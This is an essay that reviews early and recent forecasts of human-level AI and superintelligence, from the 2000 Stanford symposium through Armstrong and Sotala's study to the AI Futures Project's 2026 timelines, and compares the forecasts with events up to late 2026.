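On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The announcement, which Leitl (2000) forwarded to the Extropians list, called Kurzweil's and Moravec's books "not the works of crackpots" but described their scenarios as surrealistic. The speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panel also included the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who used a version of Holland's method to breed computer programs.

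Mike Linksvayer (2000) pointed out in a report to the Extropians list that Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. On the technology site Slashdot, csy's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* noted that nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because of whom he had chosen, so the panel's agreement is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

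The speakers did disagree about speed. Kurzweil traced exponential progress from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and expected engineers to scan the brain and reproduce its functions in silicon. He also claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools.

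Holland believed that machine intelligence would come, but not by 2100. He argued that software had not kept up with hardware and that faster computers could not make up for this. His example was the board game Go, in which adding a few rows and columns can cancel out years of progress in computer speed. Each point on the board can be empty, black or white, so enlarging the board from 19-by-19 to 21-by-21 adds 80 points and multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^80, or about 10^38. A program that had to examine every arrangement would need about 127 more doublings in speed, which would take about 190 years at eighteen months per doubling.

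The example is a good argument against exhaustive search, but a program that learns which positions matter can ignore nearly all of them, as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. Holland argued more broadly that researchers lacked a theory of intelligence. He compared the field to fusion power, which had made little progress in five decades despite billions of dollars in spending, and said that thirty-year predictions had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had such a theory, and no one at the symposium seems to have answered this objection.

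Koza reported that his programs needed about 10^15 operations to learn something comparable to one second of brain activity. Kurzweil pointed out that a program has to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it. This explains why a million intelligent machines would not each need to repeat the computation for learning, but the first machine would still require it.

The panel also debated Joy's proposal, which Moravec answered at the start of his talk, transcribed in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He argued that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He expected society to develop defenses much as animals had developed immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had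 created it. Moravec conceded that there might be considerable damage first, so his answer works only for attacks that leave enough people alive to respond.

Merkle wanted research on whether nanotechnology would favor attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favored, and Merkle said he was not sure. According to a reader's comment on csy's report, Joy then asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half thought it would favor offense and a third defense, but when Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two-thirds raised their hands. Merkle also proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines would receive their instructions from outside so that they could not run out of control. Linksvayer doubted that this would be safe, since someone might broadcast bad instructions. He thought it would be simpler to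 build machines that stopped working after a set number of tasks.

Linksvayer thought many of Joy's concerns were valid but disliked his "scaremonger/authoritarian approach". He recalled Joy putting the chance of human extinction at 30–50%. The other panelists and the members of the mailing list objected much more to Joy's remedy than to his fear, and Linksvayer did not think they had ruled extinction out.

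### Was the Singularity far away?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued for a distant date in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed with Kurzweil that ending disease and death would be good and that intelligent machines might deserve rights, but he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity. One was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle before building a human-level AI. The goal was also so far off that they might discover along the way that it was the wrong one. His own experience of AI research, which included programming soccer-playing robots, suggested to him that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go.

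Aaronson's other two reasons do not directly support a late date. One was that other people were already working on the subject, so he could do more good elsewhere. The other was the Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in history as evidence about how long history will last. If a population doubles every generation until it collapses, more than half of everyone who ever lives belongs to the last generation. Someone who knew nothing else should therefore not be surprised to be living near the end. Aaronson used the argument only as a check on optimism.

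Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible, whether they were really a hundred years away or five. Michael Vassar, another commenter, could think of only a few goals that people had reached by centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He also saw a tension with Aaronson's own view that distant goals often turn out to be the wrong ones.

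These are strong objections to the figure of centuries or millennia, but Aaronson had said he would give it only if "forced at gunpoint". He had also written that mathematicians usually cannot tell how far they are from solving a problem, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. The same ignorance makes it hard to justify ignoring an early date. Michael Nielsen, one of the skeptics in the 1998 debate, later took this view in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He argued that the probability of human-level AI should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because an estimate as low as 0.01 would require an understanding of human thought that nobody had.

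Aaronson also doubted that superintelligent minds would be incomprehensible. Any computer above a low threshold of capability can simulate any other, though perhaps very slowly, so he thought people could understand a faster mind by watching it in extreme slow motion. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because someone can carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding what the program is doing.

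Professional AI researchers were also skeptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975 during a moratorium on some of their research. The AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

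Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group working on these questions wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report did not include that explanation, so the panel's opinion was useful evidence of what experts thought but gave other people no argument to examine. Some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to learn how likely one was, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that it was unlikely.

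Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. By his account, many researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. The earlier comfort therefore seems to have depended largely on how slowly the field was moving.

### One general mind or many specialized machines?

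Kelly answered the question at Stanford with "NO WAY". He thought intelligent machines would fill many separate niches, as calculators already did, without any machine completely replacing humans. In 2011 Szabo made a similar argument from economics. Modern economies depend on extreme specialization, and for centuries people had been handing particular mental tasks to machines, such as arithmetic, accounting and typesetting. Machines had improved explosively at each task for a time, but not in general intelligence. Szabo thought that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialized machines would easily beat it in the marketplace.

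Szabo also doubted that a learning program could improve without limit. A program that breeds designs has to test them, usually in a simulation, so it can learn about the world only as far as the simulation is accurate. He observed that about twenty years of Koza's method had produced about twenty useful inventions, mostly electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. A program that tried to breed better versions of itself would have to run each one to see how well it worked. He expected programs to improve quickly where simulation was easy and slowly elsewhere, without runaway improvement.

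One reader answered that there was an obvious market for general intelligence, since Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask. Another argued that a machine able to do nearly everything an average person does through a computer would transform the economy, whether or not anyone called it "general". These replies seem right to me. A specialized machine should outperform a general one at a common, stable task, but nobody will build one for every rare task, and a general machine can use specialized tools as people use calculators. Szabo's argument about simulation is better, and it fits AlphaGo Zero's success at Go. But he also thought stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia were almost meaningless to computers, and language models later learned a great deal from such text.

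Stross (2011) objected in *Three arguments against the singularity* that nobody would want to buy a humanlike mind. He wrote that superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which he considered unlikely. Human intelligence had evolved to help a particular animal survive. Customers would want machines that understood language and took hints, but not a car that argued about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watched television all day. Conscious software would also raise the question of whether switching it off was murder, and governments might restrict such research as they restrict research on embryos.

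Stross expected AI to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Drawing on an idea from the writer Karl Schroeder, he suggested an AI whose sense of self was focused on its user, so that it perceived the user's needs as its own. He thought such an AI would be no more likely to try to improve itself than a person's right hand.

On uploading, Stross was more cautious. He did not think it impossible, but he expected a religious war over it, because a successful upload would challenge the belief in an immortal soul. He also suspected that the body and its surroundings would be harder to reproduce than the mind. (His third argument, about whether people already live in a simulation, has no bearing on when AI will arrive.)

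Several readers found the weak point in Stross's case against AI. One reader said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. Another noted that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template, leaving open whether some other kind could improve itself. The AI Stross hoped for also needs goals that reliably match its user's. Yudkowsky had argued for years that this was the hardest part of the problem, while Stross assumed that engineers would solve it in the ordinary course of making a good product.

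### The builders, whom the critics mostly ignored

In *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson thought most thoughtful enthusiasts would agree that hand-written AIs would be designed to be helpful. Stross had not discussed when AI would appear, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would be local, or whether uploads would come first.

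The same complaint applies to most of the other critics. Joy and Moravec agreed that competing companies would do the work, and Szabo's specialized machines would presumably have many makers. The AAAI panel considered how criminals and hostile governments might misuse AI, but did not discuss in its interim report who would build the most powerful systems. None of these critics examined the claim that a small team could outgrow the rest of the world, although it was one of the community's most unusual predictions. The serious criticism of that claim came from people such as Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years.

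The critics were usually responding to Kurzweil. In his reply to Aaronson, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil gave self-improving AI no role except to keep existing trends going, and treated future technology as "an amazing neat product you purchase at a store". A reader who knew only Kurzweil's account would have had little reason to ask which project might build superintelligence first.

### Did the forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

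In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Maes did not keep her data, so Kevin Kelly gathered a new set with a researcher's help and described the results in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. About half of the forecasters in his set expected the Singularity before their own deaths. Kelly proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that favorable predictions about technology mostly fall just within the forecaster's lifetime.

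His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he assumed that everyone would live to be 100. On that assumption, anyone aged 65 or younger would live to see a date 35 years away, a typical interval for AI predictions. Only half of the forecasters named a date within their assumed lifetimes, which is hardly a sign of wishful thinking. Some of the entries were also doubtful, such as Yudkowsky's target of 2005 and Bostrom's earliest hardware date, 2004. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later tested a larger collection of predictions and found almost no relationship between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait.

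Kelly had checked few other technologies, and he also offered an explanation that did not involve wishful thinking. When the world changes quickly, people find it hard to imagine life after their own deaths, so they place the things they can imagine before then. A hope of immortality also cannot explain every early date. Joy dreaded intelligent robots and still expected them by 2030, although he took that date largely from Kurzweil and Moravec, so his prediction was not independent of theirs.

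### The comparison with religion

Aaronson and Stross used the phrase "rapture of the nerds", and Szabo called the Singularity basically a religious idea. The blog Rationally Speaking (2011) joked that even the Seventh-day Adventists had learned not to make predictions that could fail within their lifetimes, but that Kurzweil had not. The Adventist movement grew out of a failed prediction that Christ would return in 1844. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Nordmann made a related complaint that the boldness of the story pushes disbelief aside, though he didn't mention God.

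In a later post, discussed in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, Stross traced the idea to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov. A reader objected that this was guilt by association, which is correct, since an idea with religious origins can still be true. The Bringsjords made a different argument in a paper mentioned in the same discussion, calling Singularitarians fideists, people who believe without evidence. One commenter answered that if the Singularity was improbable, its critics should explain why, and that calling its believers religious added nothing.

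In Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross*, Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute offered evidence instead of faith, arguing that intelligence can be engineered and that early forms of the necessary technologies already existed. But he also wrote that a Singularity was very likely for every intelligent species that survived long enough to enhance its own intelligence, which goes far beyond those two claims. When he in turn described some of his opponents' arguments as religious, The New Atlantis called the charge "intellectually lazy".

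The comparison with prophets is more useful as a warning based on past failures. Many groups have predicted that the world would be transformed within their members' lifetimes, and they have been wrong so far. That record is a good reason to assign such predictions a low initial probability and ask for strong evidence. The evidence should still be considered, and the forecasters, unlike prophets, proposed mechanisms, measured progress toward them and sometimes described what failure would look like, as Vinge did in 2007.

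The resemblance was strongest in Yudkowsky's early confidence that superintelligences would do the right thing, which he later gave up. Yudkowsky's comment in the 1998 debate had reminded Vinge of successful ideologies.

A forecaster's hopes matter most when readers have to take the date on trust. Readers can check Moravec's and Bostrom's calculations without knowing whether either man wanted to live forever. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan gave no calculation for most of its dates, so for those dates readers have good reason to ask what he hoped would happen.

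## How the early predictions compare with events up to 2026

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026, so every early forecast of one before then got the date wrong. Some of those forecasters were right about other things, so the table gives separate verdicts on the date, the substrate (what the intelligence would run on) and the builder. The verdicts on substrate and builder are based on the most capable AI systems of 2026 and would change if another kind of system reached superintelligence first.

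| Forecaster | Date | Substrate | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Within the twentieth century (missed) | Vast artificial neural circuits (borne out) | Rival states (missed) |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 (still open) | Amplified humans, more easily than AI alone (missed) | Competing companies and armies (borne out for companies) |
| Hanson, from 1994 | Uploads within about a century (still open) | Copied human brains before AI (missed) | A market of many firms (still open) |
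| Yudkowsky, 1996 | About 2025 (missed) | Computers that design faster computers (still open) | None named |
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 (still open) | Networks that learn, on brain-equivalent hardware (borne out) | None named |
| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike robots by about 2038 (still open) | Robots with $1,000 computers (missed) | Companies (borne out) |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2010 with a special effort, 2020 without (missed) | A seed AI written largely by hand (missed) | A small non-profit with outside help (missed) |
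| Hibbard, 2003 | Possibly decades away (borne out) | Learning machines on the largest computers (borne out) | Wealthy companies and governments (borne out for companies) |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | None given | A few deep insights and little hardware (missed) | A small team (missed) that outruns the world (still open) |

The latest dates Vinge and Bostrom predicted, 2030 and about 2033, have not passed. About five-sixths of Vinge's window is over, so his prediction could now come true only near the end of it. A miss would count little against Bostrom, because by 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by his date below 50%.

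### What AI runs on and who builds it

Developers make the leading systems by training neural networks in data centers full of specialized chips. They first train a network to predict text and other data, then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Good and Bostrom expected networks that learn, although Good pictured physical circuits and today's networks are mostly software. No leading system is made of hand-written modules like those in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, and nobody can yet emulate even a fly's brain.

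Vinge's preference for amplified humans is harder to judge. Many people now work with AI all day, which he would probably have counted as a step toward amplification. But the AI has improved far more than the people using it, and it increasingly finishes tasks without them.

A few very large companies build these systems or supply the computers, and Hibbard came closest to predicting this. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of as much as $740 billion for the year, much of it on data centers. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had called for at most $1 billion in total.

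DeepMind and OpenAI both started as small teams, and OpenAI as a non-profit, but they needed money and computers from Google and Microsoft respectively to build their best-known systems. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about the resources a small team would need, though he was closer to right about its chances of starting something important.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether people who predict AI repeat the same mistakes. They looked for patterns in a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival.

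To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of any range, rounded down, and used any year given with a 50% probability. He did not adjust dates for superintelligence or slightly subhuman AI, because the list had roughly equal numbers of each. He also had to decide what phrases such as "within thirty years" meant.

Using midpoints makes the predictions comparable but discards information. For example, the midpoint of Vinge's window, 2017, has passed, but the window is still open.

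Armstrong and Sotala then tested two common accusations. One was that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. They found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. All of Good's central dates also fell within the 15-to-25-year range.

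The other accusation was that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, as Kevin Kelly had proposed. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this idea because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer that range, and about two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it. The disagreement among experts is a stronger reason to doubt the predictions. Their dates often differed by fifty years, so many of the predictions had to be badly wrong whenever AI arrived.

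Armstrong and Sotala thought this was what one should expect. Research on expert judgment shows that people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever found out. They also distinguished progress by "grind", or steady work, from progress that needs a new insight. A manager can often estimate how long steady work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. (AI helped to prove it in November 2026.)

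They criticized forecasts based on Moore's law for the same reason. Anyone who makes such a forecast assumes that AI needs only steady work, and so first has to show that no new insight is needed. Bostrom had at least tried to show this by arguing that the brain might use only a few learning rules.

### Muehlhauser's warning about the sample

Muehlhauser (2016) thought nobody should draw strong conclusions from the collected forecasts. He examined 65 predictions from a collection that had also begun with a search done for the Singularity Institute. Twenty-three came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, eighteen from the futurists of the 1990s, and five from the earliest AI scientists. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

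The collection had only three predictions of human-level AI from the years between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations of computing power. The commercial excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, so it is little evidence that people were predicting human-level AI too early.

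Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how optimistic the field's founders were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the level of an adult human. The most common answer, given by 42%, was more than 50 years. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 27% within 20 years, so about 59% were too early.

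In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed the early optimists' predictions, arguing that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report expecting to be unimpressed, but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

### Shane Legg's forecast for the late 2020s

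Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of the people Kruel interviewed. In a blog post at the end of 2009, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He gave a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The average was later than the most likely year because AI could be delayed by decades but could hardly arrive decades early. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011.

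Legg, like Moravec and Bostrom, expected computers to become powerful enough. He also thought that neuroscience and machine learning were beginning to explain how the brain learns, particularly from rewards, so researchers would have useful algorithms to run on those computers. His reasoning did not depend on anyone first mapping a brain or programming a mind by hand.

According to the news site Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By this he means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, a much lower standard than superintelligence. His expectations have therefore changed little in seventeen years.

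The 2028 date in Legg's 2009 forecast was nineteen years away, in the middle of the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. A particular forecast in that range can still be right, even though forecasters may often choose such dates for bad reasons. Legg also gave a probability distribution, which makes his forecast easier to judge than Vinge's statement that he would be surprised if his own forecast was wrong. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2036, the outcome will fall outside Legg's 90% interval.

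### AI research done by AI

Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines can design better machines than people can. AI companies have not reached that point, but their systems already do part of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

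In a November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. The heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

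These numbers do not translate directly into faster progress. If 46% of a project's work took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 54% as long, so it would go about 1.9 times as fast. The actual speedup is probably smaller, because people choose which tasks to give the agents, and checking the results takes time. OpenAI also warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity.

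OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. This situation falls between the two futures that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. AI is improving AI inside a single company, as Yudkowsky expected, but the company still depends on its researchers and on chips that other firms make.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

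The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has written down more testable predictions than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the change from fully automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved earlier in three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures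 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A larger change followed on 10 November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then. By this measure, events were five months ahead of the story.

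Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. By their definition, AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is close to superintelligence, which would require AI to be *much* better than the experts.

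They reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming better software alone can cause an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
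| Use the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but the methods are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on reports from one company's staff. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so that a twofold overall speed-up includes an AI-driven part of roughly 1.7-fold. The AI-driven part could then be anywhere from 1.2-fold, which would remove most of the surprise, to 2.4-fold.

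Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. Their forecast is still better supported than those of the 1990s because they can measure how much research AI already does, whereas Vinge and Bostrom had to guess what a machine researcher would need. But nobody has yet observed AI progress from speeding up human researchers to replacing them.

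### Recent forecasters expected too little

The early enthusiasts mostly expected AI too soon, but recent forecasters have tended to underestimate its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

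| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

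The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reported that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also reported that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

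Todd gave two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he thought it might return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. He had also misread the early part of the curves that benchmark scores follow. A rise from 2% to 4% may show as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so steady improvement can be easy to miss when scores are very low.

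Todd expected leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now. AI can solve famous mathematical problems, but most of the economy has so far changed little. Max More predicted in 1998 that there would be such a delay.

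These results concern tests and sales, so they do not directly show when superintelligence will arrive. But they count against the idea that AI forecasters are always too optimistic. They also count against the complaint that AI is always thirty years away, since the AI Futures Project now forecasts that AI will outperform experts in only a year or two.

### Do Yudkowsky's early mistakes count against him?

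By 2022, Yudkowsky believed that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that readers should not trust this estimate more than those of other smart people who had studied the subject at length. He thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

Garfinkel gave two examples he considered fairly clear. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive soon and, by default, to cause human extinction. In about 2001 he had also expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled Yudkowsky's later one about AI, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

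Other examples were more open to dispute. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to cause an enormous jump in economic output. When Hanson asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong unless the AI already had nanotechnology. He suggested it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and more afterwards. Garfinkel thought even a milder version of this prediction needed much stronger arguments than Yudkowsky had given, and that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive.

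Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and estimated the existential risk from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage.

Some readers found it unfair to count opinions that Yudkowsky had formed at about twenty and long since disavowed. They added that he had labeled the date for his team's AI a guess. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose his examples. But he did not accept that the nanotechnology forecast could be dismissed as a youthful essay, because Yudkowsky had helped to found an organization and spent years acting on it. The objection about age would be more convincing if Yudkowsky had explained what those missed dates taught him about forecasting, but his later accounts of his mistakes mostly concern how hard it is to give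 an AI safe goals.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a different objection: he agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who develops new ideas in a new field. He said people with cleaner records had often just avoided making large claims. Ngo preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general view of AI considerable weight. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may still give unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

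Another commenter showed how much the risk from AI could affect the value of preventing other catastrophes. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent an engineered disease from wiping out humanity helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its original value.

Ngo thought such comparisons exaggerated the practical difference. He considered a research project that would be worthwhile only if Yudkowsky's main claims were right. Ngo gave those claims a 10% chance and supposed that Yudkowsky gave them 90%. If someone halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight, the combined chance is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. This doubles Ngo's estimate of the project's value, a small change compared with the other uncertainties in such decisions. The reasoning works for a single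 project but doesn't resolve the disease example, where the gap between 50% and 99.99% changes the answer by a factor of thousands.

Events since 2022 have strengthened Garfinkel's point about computing power, because the leading systems require enormous data centers. But the speed of AI progress has weakened the case for moderate estimates. If past errors should lower trust in forecasters, that includes the superforecasters who underestimated AI in Todd's comparison and the researchers who did not expect it to solve a great mathematical problem until about 2054. Yudkowsky's missed dates are a good reason to doubt his near-certainty, but they are not evidence that superintelligence will arrive late.
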